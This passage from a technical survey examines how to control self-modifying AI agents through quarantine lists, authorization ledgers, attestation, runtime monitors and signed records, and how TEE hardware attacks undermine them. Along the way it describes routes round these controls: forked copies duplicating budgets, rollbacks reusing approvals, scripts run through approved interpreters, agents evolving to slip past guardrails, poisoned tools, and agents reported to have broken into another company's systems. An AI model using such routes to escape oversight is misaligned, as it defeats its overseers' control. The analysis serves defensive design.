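These rules don't constrain an agent whose operator ignores them. Aylward proposes isolating such agents from the network and rewarding certified ones. Cloud providers would check an agent's certificate and refuse service to any agent in quarantine. Internet providers would block its traffic, and its operator could face fines and liability and lose insurance. Certified agents would get access to major customers and government contracts, cheaper insurance and some legal protection. Aylward argues that technical rules alone would fail because an agent without oversight is cheaper and can move to a country with weak laws.

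The Authority would publish a signed quarantine list every 15 minutes. If a T2 agent's kernel failed just after a check-in, up to five minutes could pass before the next check-in and another 15 before the next list. A trading bot could lose a lot of money in those 20 minutes. Services that required a current liveness token might refuse the agent sooner.

Internet providers would have difficulty blocking individual agents. AIGA identifies an agent by its cryptographic key, but routers filter traffic by network address. Several customers of a cloud company may share an address, so blocking one agent could cut off other customers. The agent could also move to a new address, which would stay unblocked until the blocklist was updated.

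A larger problem is that a quarantine list can only name agents that somebody has identified. An agent that never registered has no certificate to revoke, and it may look to a cloud provider like any other customer's program. To catch such agents, providers would have to require a certificate from every program that might be an agent, which would be expensive and affect a lot of ordinary software. The draft names AWS, Azure and GCP as enforcers but does not report that any of them has agreed to take part. Some proposals would build the check into AI chips instead.

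Companies that sell access to AI models are probably best placed to enforce the scheme. Many agents, including those built on Ouroboros, depend on such a company, which could require a current liveness token before answering each request. This would not stop an agent that runs a downloadable model on its operator's own computers, and the operators most determined to avoid oversight would have the strongest reason to set up their agents this way.

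## A protocol for authority when agents replace, copy or roll back themselves

Lit's vote and AIGA's modification token each decide whether one new version of an agent may run. But an agent can write two new versions and run both, and checking them separately does not limit what they can do together. To address this problem, Genliang Zhu and Chu Wang's *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* defines authorization succession, a set of rules for passing an agent's permissions and budget to its successors without increasing the total.

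Zhu and Wang begin with an agent that may spend up to 100 units and occupy one slot to run in. It writes two successors, each with harmless changes that a reviewer would be right to approve. But if each inherits the agent's permissions, the pair can spend 200 units and occupy two slots.

Successors can also combine their permissions. Suppose one is allowed to read confidential data and the other is allowed to send messages outside the company. Neither can leak the data alone, but the first can pass it to the second, which can send it out.

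Some existing agent software copies permissions from one agent to another. *AuthorityLens* (2026), a study of coding agents that start helper agents, finds that helpers in Codex inherit the main agent's permissions and approval settings. In one configuration of OpenCode, a similar tool, each of four kinds of helper, including one meant only for exploring code, could produce all 537 outcomes that the main agent could. *Token Budgets* (2026) lists 63 confirmed reports of agents exceeding their budgets, with several causes.

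Attestation does not prevent this. In the earlier example, a second machine running version B would also report the hash b7, so the key service would send it the key too. SGX, an Intel TEE that isolates individual programs, cannot distinguish two copies of the same program on one machine, and both can open the same sealed data. Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026) analysed 72 SGX applications in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* and found 14 vulnerable to attacks that exploit this.

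### How a successor takes over

The protocol relies on two pieces of software that the agent cannot modify. A ledger records every version, its parent, its permissions and what it has spent. A broker checks the ledger before allowing any protected action, such as a payment. The broker can therefore stop a version that is already running, which Lit's key service cannot do.

A replacement works like this:

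1. The agent writes a candidate, which runs in quarantine. Operators can test it there, but the broker refuses its requests.
2. The ledger registers the candidate under a new serial number, with its parent and a hash of its manifest. In the prototype, the manifest has eight fields, which cover the code, choice of model, add-on skills, memory rules and enforcement settings, among other things.
3. A certifier outside the candidate's control approves that exact registration. The candidate cannot approve itself, and neither can a copy of it or another account under the same control.
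4. The ledger reserves the permissions and budget that the candidate will receive. In the prototype, the old version cannot spend anything more while the reservation is in place.
5. In a single transaction, the ledger disables the old version and enables the new one.

In the last step, the ledger has to disable the old version and enable the new one in a single transaction. A crash between two separate transactions could leave both versions able to spend if the new one was enabled first, or neither able to work if the old one was disabled first.

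The successor gets only what its parent has left. In one test, an agent had spent 90 of its 100 tokens before the replacement, and the ledger let the successor spend the last ten and no more. For each resource, the ledger maintains this rule:

amount spent by all versions so far + amount left to active versions ≤ original grant

Zhu and Wang prove that this holds after any sequence of permitted steps if ten premises are true. A second limit caps what all active versions may hold at one time, and it still applies if someone outside the system issues a new grant.

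### Copies share one budget

When an agent splits into several successors, which Zhu and Wang call a fork, the ledger divides its remaining authority among them. An agent that has spent 25 of its 100 units could give one successor 50 and the other 25. The parent loses its authority in the same transaction. In the prototype, only one successor can hold a given permission, so the two could not both make payments.

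This fixes the doubled budget, but the leak is harder to prevent. In the full theory, a permission describes a complete action, including where the data came from and where it is going. Permission to read confidential data and permission to send messages would therefore not together allow sending confidential data. But the broker can enforce this only if it can trace where the contents of each message came from. The prototype treats permissions as simple labels and does not trace data.

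Dividing a budget can also waste part of it. If one successor needs only five of its 50 units and the other runs out, the protocol has no way to transfer the spare 45. Someone with outside authority could issue a new grant, called an independent re-root, but only after every active version has lost its authority. A large group of agents working in parallel would therefore have to stop because one of them needed a larger budget.

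Other designs let the parent keep working. In *L3M* (2026), a parent lends part of its budget to its children, and the software refuses any child that requests wider permissions than its parent has. However, the spending limit covers only one batch of loans at a time. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) requires that the combined budgets of children running at the same time not exceed the parent's remaining budget.

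### Revoking a version and its descendants

Each version's record identifies all of its ancestors. To revoke a version, the ledger adds it to a permanent list, and the broker refuses any version that has a listed ancestor. If a grandchild has been offline for a month, nobody needs to find or notify it, because the broker will refuse its next request. Under Lit's rule, by contrast, removing one hash doesn't affect later versions, which have their own entries on Lit's list.

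Revoking a whole line of descent makes sense for an agent that copies its own code. Suppose an operator discovers that version 3 contained a back door. Versions 4 to 9 may have inherited it, and revoking version 3 stops all of them. But it also stops version 9 even if that version has removed the back door. Version 9's code could run again only under a new grant from outside.

*VERA* (2026) uses a narrower rule for agents that receive permissions from several parties. It withdraws only the link between two agents, and an agent stays active if it still has authority by another route. This would be useful when an agent works for two companies and only one wants to withdraw its permission. In Zhu and Wang's protocol, each version has only one parent, so there is no other route to preserve.

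Revocation cannot reverse a payment that the broker has already allowed. It may also fail to stop work that the agent has handed to other systems. Zhu and Wang's companion paper, *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026), gives examples such as queued jobs, scheduled tasks and credentials passed to other programs, which can all outlast the process that created them. The broker can stop them only if they have to go through it again.

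### Rollback without a refund

Zhu and Wang's protocol, unlike Lit's, treats a restored version as a new one, even if every byte is the same. The restored version gets a new serial number, has the current version as its parent, and needs a new approval. Its budget is whatever the current version has left, so an agent cannot spend 100 units, return to an earlier version and spend them again.

In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) show what can go wrong without such records. They tested Claude Code, running on the Qwen3-32B model, with simulated outside services. An employee could get a manager's single-use approval to delete one customer's data, have the agent use it, and then restore the agent to a point before the deletion. The restored agent still had the approval and could use it to delete a different customer's data. Both attempts succeeded when the server checked only that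 the approval was genuine. When the server also kept a record of used approvals, it rejected every attempt.

Zhu and Wang's ledger keeps such a record, but it would not prevent another problem in the same experiment. The agent made a payment, crashed, and was restored to a point before the payment. It then paid again with a new reference number, so the bank treated the payment as a new transaction. Duplicate payments occurred in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. Like the bank, the ledger recognises a repeated request by its identifier, so it would probably allow the second payment and deduct it from the budget. The budget would limit the total loss, but an agent with $2,000 left could still pay a $500 bill four times. Zheng and colleagues propose having a language model compare each request after a restore with a log of earlier actions, but they have not built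 this.

Requiring a new approval could delay an urgent rollback. Operators cannot collect approvals in advance, because each reservation is tied to the current state of the ledger and becomes invalid when the ledger changes. This stops an agent from saving an approval for months, as it might be able to do with AIGA's modification token, but it also means that somebody has to be available to approve a rollback at any hour.

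### What attestation and signatures could supply

Zhu and Wang's proof applies only if its ten premises hold. The table lists them in plain words, with the five about software correctness in one row.

| Premise | Could attestation or multi-signature approval supply it? |
|---|---|
| Every protected action goes through the broker | Partly. Sealed keys can stop the agent from acting without the broker, but someone has to find and close every other route. |
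| Identities and approvals are genuine | Mostly. Attestation can identify the running code, and signatures can show which keys approved it. |
| Certifiers are independent of the candidate | Partly. Signatures from several organisations help, but a signature does not show who really controls a key. |
| Each approval names the old version, the new version and the authority that passes between them | Mostly. Approvers can sign all of these details, but the ledger must still check the totals. |
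| Nobody can erase the ledger's records or return them to an earlier state | No. This needs protected storage or an outside record. |
| The software records every version's parent, adds up authority correctly, completes each change fully or not at all, always checks revocations, and never charges twice for an identical retry | Only indirectly. Attestation can show that reviewed software is running, but not that the reviewers were right about it. |

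Running the ledger inside a TEE does not fully protect its records. Briongos and colleagues explain that SGX does not guarantee that sealed data is up to date, so a dishonest host could restart the ledger with yesterday's records, in which the agent still had 100 units. A hardware counter that only goes up can reveal the rollback, but SGX has none available in the cloud. Counters also don't prevent copying. Three of the 14 vulnerable applications used them and could still be cloned. Two copies of the ledger, each showing 100 units available, would recreate the problem that Zhu and Wang set out to solve.

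An operator could keep the records on a public blockchain, as Lit does with its list of approved versions. Nine of the 72 SGX applications used a decentralised ledger to prevent such attacks. But recording every small payment there would add cost and delay.

Multi-signature approval fits the protocol more easily. The protocol requires at least one certifier outside the candidate's control, and an operator could instead require three of five. The certifiers would sign new versions, new grants and changes to the broker, while the broker would handle individual payments automatically.

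### Tests on 32 constructed cases

Zhu and Wang tested a prototype on 32 cases they wrote themselves. It should allow 14 and deny 18. In 24 cases, the agent changes one of six things, such as its code, its choice of model or its memory rules, and the change leaves its permissions alone, reduces them, expands them or weakens a control. The other eight cases involve whole versions of the agent. The ledger should allow a normal replacement and a new outside grant, and refuse the other six, which include a split that duplicates a budget and a candidate that approves itself.

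They compared the full protocol with four simpler rules, which are simplified models and not existing products.

| Rule | Correct out of 32 | Mistakes |
|---|---:|---|
| Full protocol | 32 | None |
| A fixed ceiling for each version separately | 29 | Allowed duplicated authority and two violations involving inherited authority |
| Revocation of delegated permissions | 23 | Missed nine violations, including weakened controls and a rollback |
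| Refuse every changed hash | 18 | Refused all 14 acceptable cases |
| Ignore changes while the session lasts | 14 | Allowed all 18 violations |

These scores depend heavily on the mix of cases. The last two rules gave the same answer every time, so their scores are just counts of the cases that should be denied or allowed. If 11 of Hope's 1,085 commits were harmful, a rule that ignored changes would be right 99% of the time while letting through every harmful one. The ceiling's score of 29 also overstates how well it works, because its three mistakes are the kind of problem the protocol exists to prevent.

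Zhu and Wang also killed the program at 16 points while it was saving a handover to disk. After restarting, it recovered the complete old state 12 times and the complete new state four times, and never left both versions active or both inactive. They also tried 32 different orders of commands from two rival successors, and exactly one successor won each time. The commands ran one after another, so the test does not show how a ledger spread across several machines would behave during a network failure.

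A separate program checked the records of these decisions. It accepted all 64 genuine records (each case ran twice, with a different way of sending commands each time) and rejected 28 that Zhu and Wang had altered. They had recalculated the outer hashes after each alteration, so a mismatch in those hashes could not reveal the change.

### Trials with two existing systems

Zhu and Wang also connected the prototype to two public systems. *Code Is the Body* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) describes OurArk, in which each personal agent keeps its code, prompts and tools in its own repository. The agent can propose changes to itself, but a person decides whether to merge them. The agent can also serve as the source for a descendant with a different name and purpose.

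In the OurArk trial, Zhu and Wang created a descendant with 176 inherited files and restarted it in a new process. Of its 753 tests, five were skipped and none failed. The ledger then transferred authority from parent to descendant. The broker allowed an action by the descendant and refused the same action by the parent.

The researchers used the Darwin Gödel Machine's own editing tool to make one change they had written in advance. They started the changed copy and transferred authority to it, and the broker again refused the old version. They did not run the full self-improvement loop, which needs access to outside language models, containers, a network connection and downloaded benchmarks. The prototype also gave the expected answers when they replayed the 32 cases with each system, but these 64 replays were not new acts of self-modification.

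Each trial replaced one version with another. Neither had a real agent split into two that shared a budget, and Zhao and Zhao had not tested sibling agents in OurArk either. The broker was a separate program that Zhu and Wang did not build into either system, so the trials don't show that it would catch every action a real agent might take.

The perfect score mainly shows that the prototype follows its own design, because the same people wrote the rules, the cases and the expected answers. The files published with the paper do not include the prototype or its test records, so outsiders cannot use them to repeat the tests.

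The prototype also does not verify real signatures. It looks up the certifier's stated name in a fixed table and checks that different parties control the certifier and the candidate's proposer, but it does not check who sent the approval. An agent that could send commands to the ledger under a certifier's name might therefore approve its own successor. A real system would have to verify signatures at this step, and could require several.

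### The cost of approving exact hashes

The comparison makes approval by exact hash look worse than it would be in practice. Zhu and Wang's version of the rule refuses a changed agent outright, while Lit refuses it only until two approvers have signed. With approvers, the 14 acceptable cases could eventually pass, but this would cause delays and take up the approvers' time.

Their own protocol does not remove that burden, because a change to any of the eight fields creates a new candidate that needs independent approval. But this approval could take less effort than human review. For example, a program could check whether the new version's permissions have grown.

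Such a program has to work out what a change does, which the descriptions in the 32 cases already stated. With real code, the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) notes that a large outside change may not matter to an agent's permissions, while a small change to a setting may. In an example from *Matoi* (2026), a settings update adds a data export to a customer-support operation without changing the operation's name. Refusing every new hash would catch the export if the hash covered the settings, but approvers would also have to repeat their analysis after unrelated changes. *Matoi* therefore explores when they can safely reuse an earlier analysis.

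Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose a middle course. When users grant permissions, they also set a ceiling and list the kinds of change that the grant will survive. The list might include new wording in a prompt but not a new tool. If the agent makes a change that is not on the list, a monitor suspends the grant, even if the agent's next action would be well below the ceiling. Otherwise, its permissions can shrink freely and can grow if there is evidence to justify it:

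permissions in force = permissions proposed ∩ ceiling

The symbol ∩ means that only permissions in both sets apply. Good test results can therefore give an agent more of the permissions the user has already agreed to, but none beyond those. Zhang and Zhang insist on this limit because agents often produce their own test results and could use them to justify giving themselves more power.

They have not measured how often their method would suspend harmless agents or let harmful ones continue. The ceiling is also hard to choose, since a high one gives little protection and a low one interrupts useful work. The method does not cover groups of agents, but its verdict could be used as evidence in Zhu and Wang's ledger for decisions about whether a successor may take over.

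Exact hashes cannot tell identical copies apart. The exact-hash rule still caught all 18 violations, which suggests that none of the 32 cases tested this. Exact hashes also miss an agent's move from testing software to releasing it if the agent itself hasn't changed. Zhang and Zhang count this move as a reason to reconsider the agent's permissions, because its next action could do much more harm. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests tying credentials to a hash that also covers the prompt, model, tools and memory. That would detect more changes, but an agent like Hope would need constant reapproval.

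An operator could use exact hashes for the parts that should rarely change, such as the ledger, the broker and the list of approvers. Automated checks could then approve ordinary changes to the agent, as long as its ceiling was low enough that the operator could tolerate a mistake. This would protect money better than confidential data, because a bad version could leak the data by reading and sending it once, however small its budget.

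## Proof-of-Guardrail and what a software measurement leaves out

In several of the systems described so far, the measurement would miss changes to an agent's prompts or memory. For an ordinary program, a measurement needs to cover little more than the program and its settings. An AI agent also depends on the text it reads, the tools it calls and a language model that often runs on another company's computers.

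Proof-of-Guardrail, which researchers at Sahara AI and the University of Southern California released in March 2026, deliberately leaves the agent out of the measurement. The hardware measures only a public program that filters the agent's messages, so the agent can change at any time without anyone approving the edit. The filter therefore has to stop whatever harm a bad edit might cause.

### What a version includes

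If the measurement covers only an agent's program file, the rest of the agent can change in several ways:

| Part of the agent | How it can change | What the measurement would have to cover |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The agent edits a text file | The file, every time the agent loads it |
| Memory | The agent saves a note after a conversation | Every note, as soon as the agent saves it |
| Tools | The agent connects to a new service, or the owner of an old one changes it | The tool's description, and its code if the owner provides it |
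| Scripts | The agent writes or downloads a file and runs it | Every file that the agent can execute |
| Remote model | The provider replaces the model behind the same name | Evidence from the provider's own machines |

A prompt or memory can do as much damage as a line of code, even though it may look harmless because it is only text. Zhou (2026) points out in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* that tool definitions and a user's words are indistinguishable once they are inside the model. A note could therefore lead an agent to copy every invoice to a certain address, and it may be harder to find than code among all the agent's other notes.

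Agents also have many tools to choose from. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for one standard, the Model Context Protocol. Many tools run on their owners' servers, so an approver who reads a tool's code today can't be sure the same code will run tomorrow.

A remote model is the hardest part to measure. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) distinguish evidence that a particular program produced an output from evidence that data came from a particular source. An encrypted connection to a model provider gives only the second kind, showing that a reply came from the provider's server but not which model produced it.

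### A measured filter around a private agent

Proof-of-Guardrail addresses a problem for people who use somebody else's agent. The developer may claim that a guardrail, a program that checks messages and blocks unsafe ones, protects users. Users cannot verify this, and the developer may not want to publish the agent's prompts. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* describes a way to prove that the guardrail ran while the agent stays secret:

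1. The developer puts the guardrail and its settings in a wrapper, a program with public source code that handles everything going into and out of the agent.
2. An enclave loads the wrapper and records its measurement, m.
3. The wrapper loads the private agent as data. The measurement stays the same.
4. A user sends a message, x. The wrapper runs the agent, applies the guardrail and obtains a response, r.
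5. The wrapper requests a signed attestation document that contains m and a hash of the exchange, d = Hash(x, r).
6. The user checks the signature, works out m from the public code, and recalculates d from the message and the response.

If m matches, the public wrapper was running. That wrapper submits a response for signing only after the guardrail has checked it, so a matching d shows that the guardrail checked this response.

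The researchers built the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and ran it in an Amazon Nitro Enclave with GPT-5.1 as the model. Inside the enclave, a small local server is the only route to the model, so the guardrail receives every prompt, tool call and answer.

Proof-of-Guardrail also reports tests of three kinds of tampering: changing a line of the guardrail's code (ten times), a random byte of the attestation document (100 times) and the response (100 times). Verification failed every time, which confirms that the hashes and signatures work as designed. The tests did not include an agent that tried to get around the wrapper, which would be the main concern with a self-modifying agent.

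Running inside the enclave made responses and guardrail checks 25% to 38% slower. Producing an attestation took about 100 milliseconds, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary server, mainly because the enclave has to hold the whole system in memory. That is about $140 a month instead of $8, which a company could easily afford but a hobbyist might not.

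The demonstration on the messaging service Telegram gives a weaker guarantee than the general design. In the demonstration, the agent requests the attestation itself, and the signed data doesn't include the user's message. A developer could therefore take the answer "Yes, that is safe", with its genuine attestation, and present it as the reply to a different question.

### What the proof does not show

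The researchers insist that nobody should advertise their system as proof of safety, partly because guardrails make mistakes. In their tests, Llama Guard 3, a model that looks for unsafe content, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were harmless. A harmful answer that the guardrail misses gets the same valid attestation as a good one. If an agent made three unsafe attempts and the guardrail's errors were independent, at least one would get through 84% of the time.

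Publishing the guardrail also lets a dishonest developer practise getting past it. The researchers give the example of a financial news agent that misleads users with false advice while showing them a valid proof that the guardrail ran.

With a self-modifying agent, this could happen even if the developer is honest. Suppose the agent keeps whichever edits help it complete more tasks, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. A blocked answer counts as a failure, so an edit that happens to get answers past the guardrail looks like an improvement. After many rounds, the agent might become good at evading the guardrail. The researchers did not test an agent that changes over time.

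The agent can also change without leaving any trace in the attestation. If version A replaces itself with version B behind the same wrapper, both produce m. Either version, and every later one, could unseal a key sealed to m. This lets a developer improve a private agent without publishing it, but approvers cannot tell from the attestation which version they are dealing with.

The wrapper could fix part of this by hashing the agent at load time and adding the hash to the signed data. Users would then know when the agent had changed, even though its contents stayed private. A key service could also require three signatures on the new hash before releasing the most sensitive keys. However, the hash would describe the agent only as it was when loaded.

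### Checking the model, the tools and the prompt

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* checks the model, the tools and the system prompt, which Proof-of-Guardrail leaves out. It does not check the binary, the container or the host machine. The approved values are in the agent's identity token, so an organisation that receives a request can check them too.

The researchers simulated 14 kinds of attack on agents built with five different models. These three are the ones that the set-up check should catch:

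| Attack | Stopped without the set-up check | Stopped with it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Replace the model | 0% | 100% |
| Replace a tool with a poisoned one | 81% | 100% |
| Add a hidden instruction to the system prompt | 27% | 100% |

The replacement model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did the agent's job, so nobody would have noticed the swap from its behaviour. This is good evidence that an agent's prompt and model need checking as well as its program. But the check made no difference to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that the agent reads. The full system stopped that attack about half the time, roughly as often as the models did with no defence.

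The check is also easier to evade than its perfect scores suggest. It identifies a tool by its module and function names, so an agent could apparently rewrite the tool's code, keep both names, and pass. The agent's host machine reports the measurements, and ATI cannot detect whether the host has falsified them. In the simulation, the check runs once, when a request first arrives, and does not cover agents the request reaches later.

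ATI would stop a self-modifying agent from using a new prompt until somebody approved it. That is useful if prompts rarely change, but it would hold up an agent like Hope several times a day.

### Between loading and running

Attestation usually establishes load-time integrity (the right software started) rather than run-time integrity (it is still the right software an hour or a month later). Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, warn that a program can pass its check at startup and then load unauthorised code or start sending out data. MITRE's announcement of the draft, *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, calls run-time attestation "largely undefined".

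A self-modifying agent changes after loading as part of its normal work, while most programs do so only if something has gone wrong. The agent may not need to restart, so a check at startup could miss weeks of changes.

Interpreters widen this gap. An interpreter is a program, such as Python, that reads instructions from a text file and carries them out. Even after approvers inspect Python, rebuild it from source and sign its hash, the agent can write a script that nobody has seen and run it with Python. Python's hash does not change, and the operating system treats opening a script much like opening any other file. A rule that allows only approved programs to run would not block the script, because the only program running is Python.

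The measured image in Proof-of-Guardrail contains two interpreters, Python and Node.js. The researchers acknowledge that an agent able to run commands inside the enclave might bypass the guardrail. For example, a script might assemble a forbidden message from harmless pieces and send it directly to the program in the enclave that requests attestations. The message would then carry a genuine signature even though the guardrail had never checked it.

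Proof-of-Guardrail suggests allowing the developer's agent to contain only prompts and other non-executable files. This should close the route through Python, but it would prevent an agent like Hope from writing its own tools. The operator could let such an agent run its code somewhere without sealed keys and have the wrapper check the results, as with a coding agent under Lit's rule. A prompt can still make the agent behave badly, because the language model acts on ordinary sentences much as an interpreter runs code.

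### Watching what the agent does

*Attestation is All You Need* traces the attestation of behaviour back to a 2004 paper by Haldar and colleagues, who called it semantic remote attestation. In 2006, the PRIMA system added rules about how information may flow between programs. Kil and colleagues argued in 2009 that attestation has to cover properties that change while a system runs. A 2023 system called ARI checked whether machines such as robots and vehicles carried out their missions as intended.

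All of these require someone to define correct behaviour in advance. An engineer can often work out that definition from a fixed program's code, but when an agent keeps rewriting its code, the definition has to remain useful for versions that do not exist yet.

Spina and colleagues propose checking a running system every 60 seconds by default. Software inside the TEE compares important parts of the operating system with known values, and new processes and network connections with lists of those the operator expects. Operators can start in a "learn mode", in which unusual behaviour raises an alert but the system keeps its trusted status.

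It would be hard to learn what is normal for a self-modifying agent, because each version may behave differently from the last. If the operator kept adding the agent's new behaviors to the list to stop the alerts, the agent would in effect be setting its own limits. Spina and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker who stays within the expected pattern, or hides data in a permitted connection, will not set off an alarm.

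AEGIS, the system in *Attestation is All You Need*, avoids the problem of changing behavior by basing an agent's limits on its job. It is for agents on shared scientific computers. Before an agent starts, it gets a signed profile that lists the files, network addresses and tools its job requires and how much data it may move. An operating-system monitor records the agent's actions and sends signed evidence to a central verifier every second. If the agent breaks its limits, AEGIS can slow it down, cut off its access to shared files, or stop it. The profile applies to the job, so rewriting the agent doesn't change what it may do.

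The researchers attacked the system in four ways, three times each, and AEGIS detected every attack in about half a second. It raised no false alarms over 42 ordinary actions, although that is a small sample. In a separate controlled test, when the researchers turned off its list of known malicious instructions, it caught only three of the four attacks. That matters for a self-modifying agent, whose mistakes may not resemble any known attack.

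AEGIS detects a violation after it happens, and a delay of half a second can be too long. In the live tests, the four attacks sent out 68, 50, 519 and 503 bytes before AEGIS detected them. The same kinds of attack sent 68, 50, 519 and 521 bytes in total in the controlled tests, so nearly all the stolen data had probably been sent before detection. Fifty bytes is enough for a typical private key. The delay also grows with the interval between checks. A violation at a random moment goes undetected for half an interval on average, which is 30 seconds if checks run every 60 seconds.

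The profile must also be correct. AEGIS can use a language model to write one from a description of the job, but the researchers recommend human review where security matters most. If the agent could edit the job description, it could widen its own limits. AEGIS also assumes that nobody has tampered with the operating system's core, so the agent must not have administrator rights.

### A signed record of what ran

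Another option is to let the agent work and keep evidence for later. TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, is an open format for this evidence. The company OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and contributed it to the Linux Foundation (2026) in August. The foundation's announcement names the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that the foundation and OPAQUE later removed all mentions of the coalition from their statements.

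The sample record in PyPI's *TRACE v0.1* contains the model's name, a hash of its weights, a hardware measurement, and hashes of the policy in force and the agent's tool calls, all covered by one signature. The sample has no separate field for the system prompt or memory. So an agent that rewrote its prompt could keep producing valid records that did not show the change, unless the operator had included the prompt in the measured software or the policy.

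The hash of the tool calls has a similar limit. An investigator can use it to check that a transcript is genuine, but can't recover the transcript from it. If the operator has deleted the transcript, the hash shows only that some tool calls were made.

OPAQUE cites a July incident to argue that such evidence is necessary. During a security evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OPAQUE said that written policies and sandbox settings do not prove which controls remained in force. That is a fair point. A TRACE record might have helped investigators reconstruct what happened, but it would not have stopped the agents unless another system had required an acceptable record before letting them act.

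TRACE is still a developer preview, and its format may change. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads of the TRACE software in ten weeks. Such counts often include automated downloads, and they do not measure how many organisations produce or check TRACE records.

### Measuring everything or trusting a guard

An operator can include the code, prompts, tools and memory in the measurement and have approvers sign every change. The key service could then identify the agent exactly, except for any remote model it uses. But each new memory would need approval, so in practice the operator would have to freeze the memory or clear it at every restart.

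The alternative is to measure a small, fixed guard that holds the keys and checks each action the agent requests. The unmodifiable kernel in the AIGA draft is such a guard. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also recommends checking every tool call when the agent makes it, instead of relying on broad permission granted at the start.

Approvers would have much less to do if they reviewed only the guard. If it changed once a month and three approvers each spent eight hours on the new version, they would need 24 person-hours a month. Reviewing all of Hope's changes would take that many hours in less than two days. Spina and colleagues suggest a way to separate the two kinds of approval. The platform's supplier sets the approved hashes for the operating system and the monitoring software, and a customer's administrator cannot override them. Outside approvers could similarly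 sign for the guard and its rules, while the operator signs for the agent.

The guard can stop only what its rules describe. In the ATI simulation, applying rules at each tool call raised the share of repeated transactions stopped from 15% to 75%, and the share of unauthorised changes to another organisation's records stopped from 16% to 71%. The rest got through partly because some calls did not match the rules. For example, the rule against repeated transactions looks for a transaction number, which some models left out.

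For an agent that edits itself several times a day, the guard is probably the only workable choice. It suits an agent that pays invoices, because the operator can set a spending limit and a list of permitted recipients, and the guard can enforce both no matter how the agent rewrites itself. An agent that gives medical advice does harm through what it says, and Llama Guard's results show how unreliable a filter is at judging text. Its operator would do better to freeze the prompts and memory, have people approve them together with the code, and let the agent change only as often as those people can review the changes.

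## Attacks on attestation hardware in 2025 and 2026

Whether approvers sign for a whole agent or only for a fixed guard around it, the key service relies on an attestation report to identify what is running. An attacker who can forge the report can get the keys released to a version nobody approved, and one who can read an approved machine's memory can take the keys from there without forging a report.

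Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers did both of these things to current server processors. They always needed administrative control of the server or physical access to it, so the danger depends on who has that control or access.

### Attacks that need physical access

The TEE.fail attack became public in October 2025. To carry it out, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (*TEE.fail*) needed physical access to the server, a small device that fits inside it and a modified operating system. The equipment cost less than $1,000 and is available second-hand, whereas earlier research had put the price of such a set-up at about $170,000. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says the attack takes three minutes.

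The researchers extracted attestation keys from up-to-date Intel servers with fully trusted status. Anyone with such a key can sign a report about any software on any computer, even one without a TEE. In the earlier example, an operator could run version B on an ordinary server and send the key service a report containing a1, the hash of version A. The nonce would not prevent this, because the operator would receive it before signing the false report.

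On AMD's recent Zen 5 servers, the researchers took signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine. This compromises that program but does not allow forged attestation. They also presented a genuine attestation from an NVIDIA graphics chip in another computer as if it came from their own machine. This let them run AI workloads without any protection while passing NVIDIA's check.

Chuang and colleagues write that forged Intel attestation reports can bypass the protection of every application that relies on dstack, the software beneath Lit Protocol's service. A forged report could contain the compose hash of any release that Lit's approvers had signed. Lit's key service also checks that the machine is on an approved list, so a key from an unlisted machine should not be enough to pass.

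The Secret network, a private-transaction blockchain with a market value of $57 million, shares a single master key among all the machines that validate its transactions. The researchers obtained the key by attacking one machine. An operator of self-modifying agents could limit the damage from such an attack by giving each machine its own keys, although Lit relies on a single root key.

Neither AMD nor Intel offered a fix. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for its technology. Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research does not change its position that such attacks are out of scope.

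The DDRop attack, made public in September 2026, is cheaper still. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists parts costing $159, excluding research and assembly. The attacker must control the server's software and visit briefly once to install the device, but can do everything else through software. The researchers have published their designs, so another attacker could skip much of the research.

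Researchers demonstrated two attacks on Intel's TDX. In one, they read the memory of another user's protected virtual machine. In the other, they started their own virtual machine and made it report the measurement of legitimate software. Intel has a stronger protection setting that blocks the first attack but not the second. The second attack matters more for self-modifying agents, because an operator who wants to run an unapproved version would be attacking their own virtual machine.

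SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the attack affects AMD's technology less than Intel's and that a simple software patch is not feasible. Both companies acknowledged the findings but said the attack was outside their threat models, which define the attackers a product is meant to withstand.

### Attacks through the host's software

The other attacks work from the host and need no visit to the server.

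In January 2026, researchers at the German centre CISPA disclosed StackWarp, an attack that requires privileged control of an AMD server. According to The Hacker News (2026), an attacker can use it to recover a private key from one faulty signature, get past password prompts, and run code in the virtual machine's kernel. The attacker does not need to forge an attestation report, because the software is altered after it has loaded and the original measurement still matches the approved one.

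AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* attributes the flaw to inadequate access controls. In July and October 2025, before the disclosure, AMD released updates to its microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor. The Hacker News quotes advice to check whether hyperthreading is on. Hyperthreading lets two programs share a processor core.

SecurityWeek considers real-world StackWarp attacks unlikely and suggests that they would come from rogue employees of a cloud provider or from sophisticated intruders. This is less reassuring for approvers trying to restrain an operator than for an ordinary cloud customer, because the operator may already control the host and has a reason to attack it.

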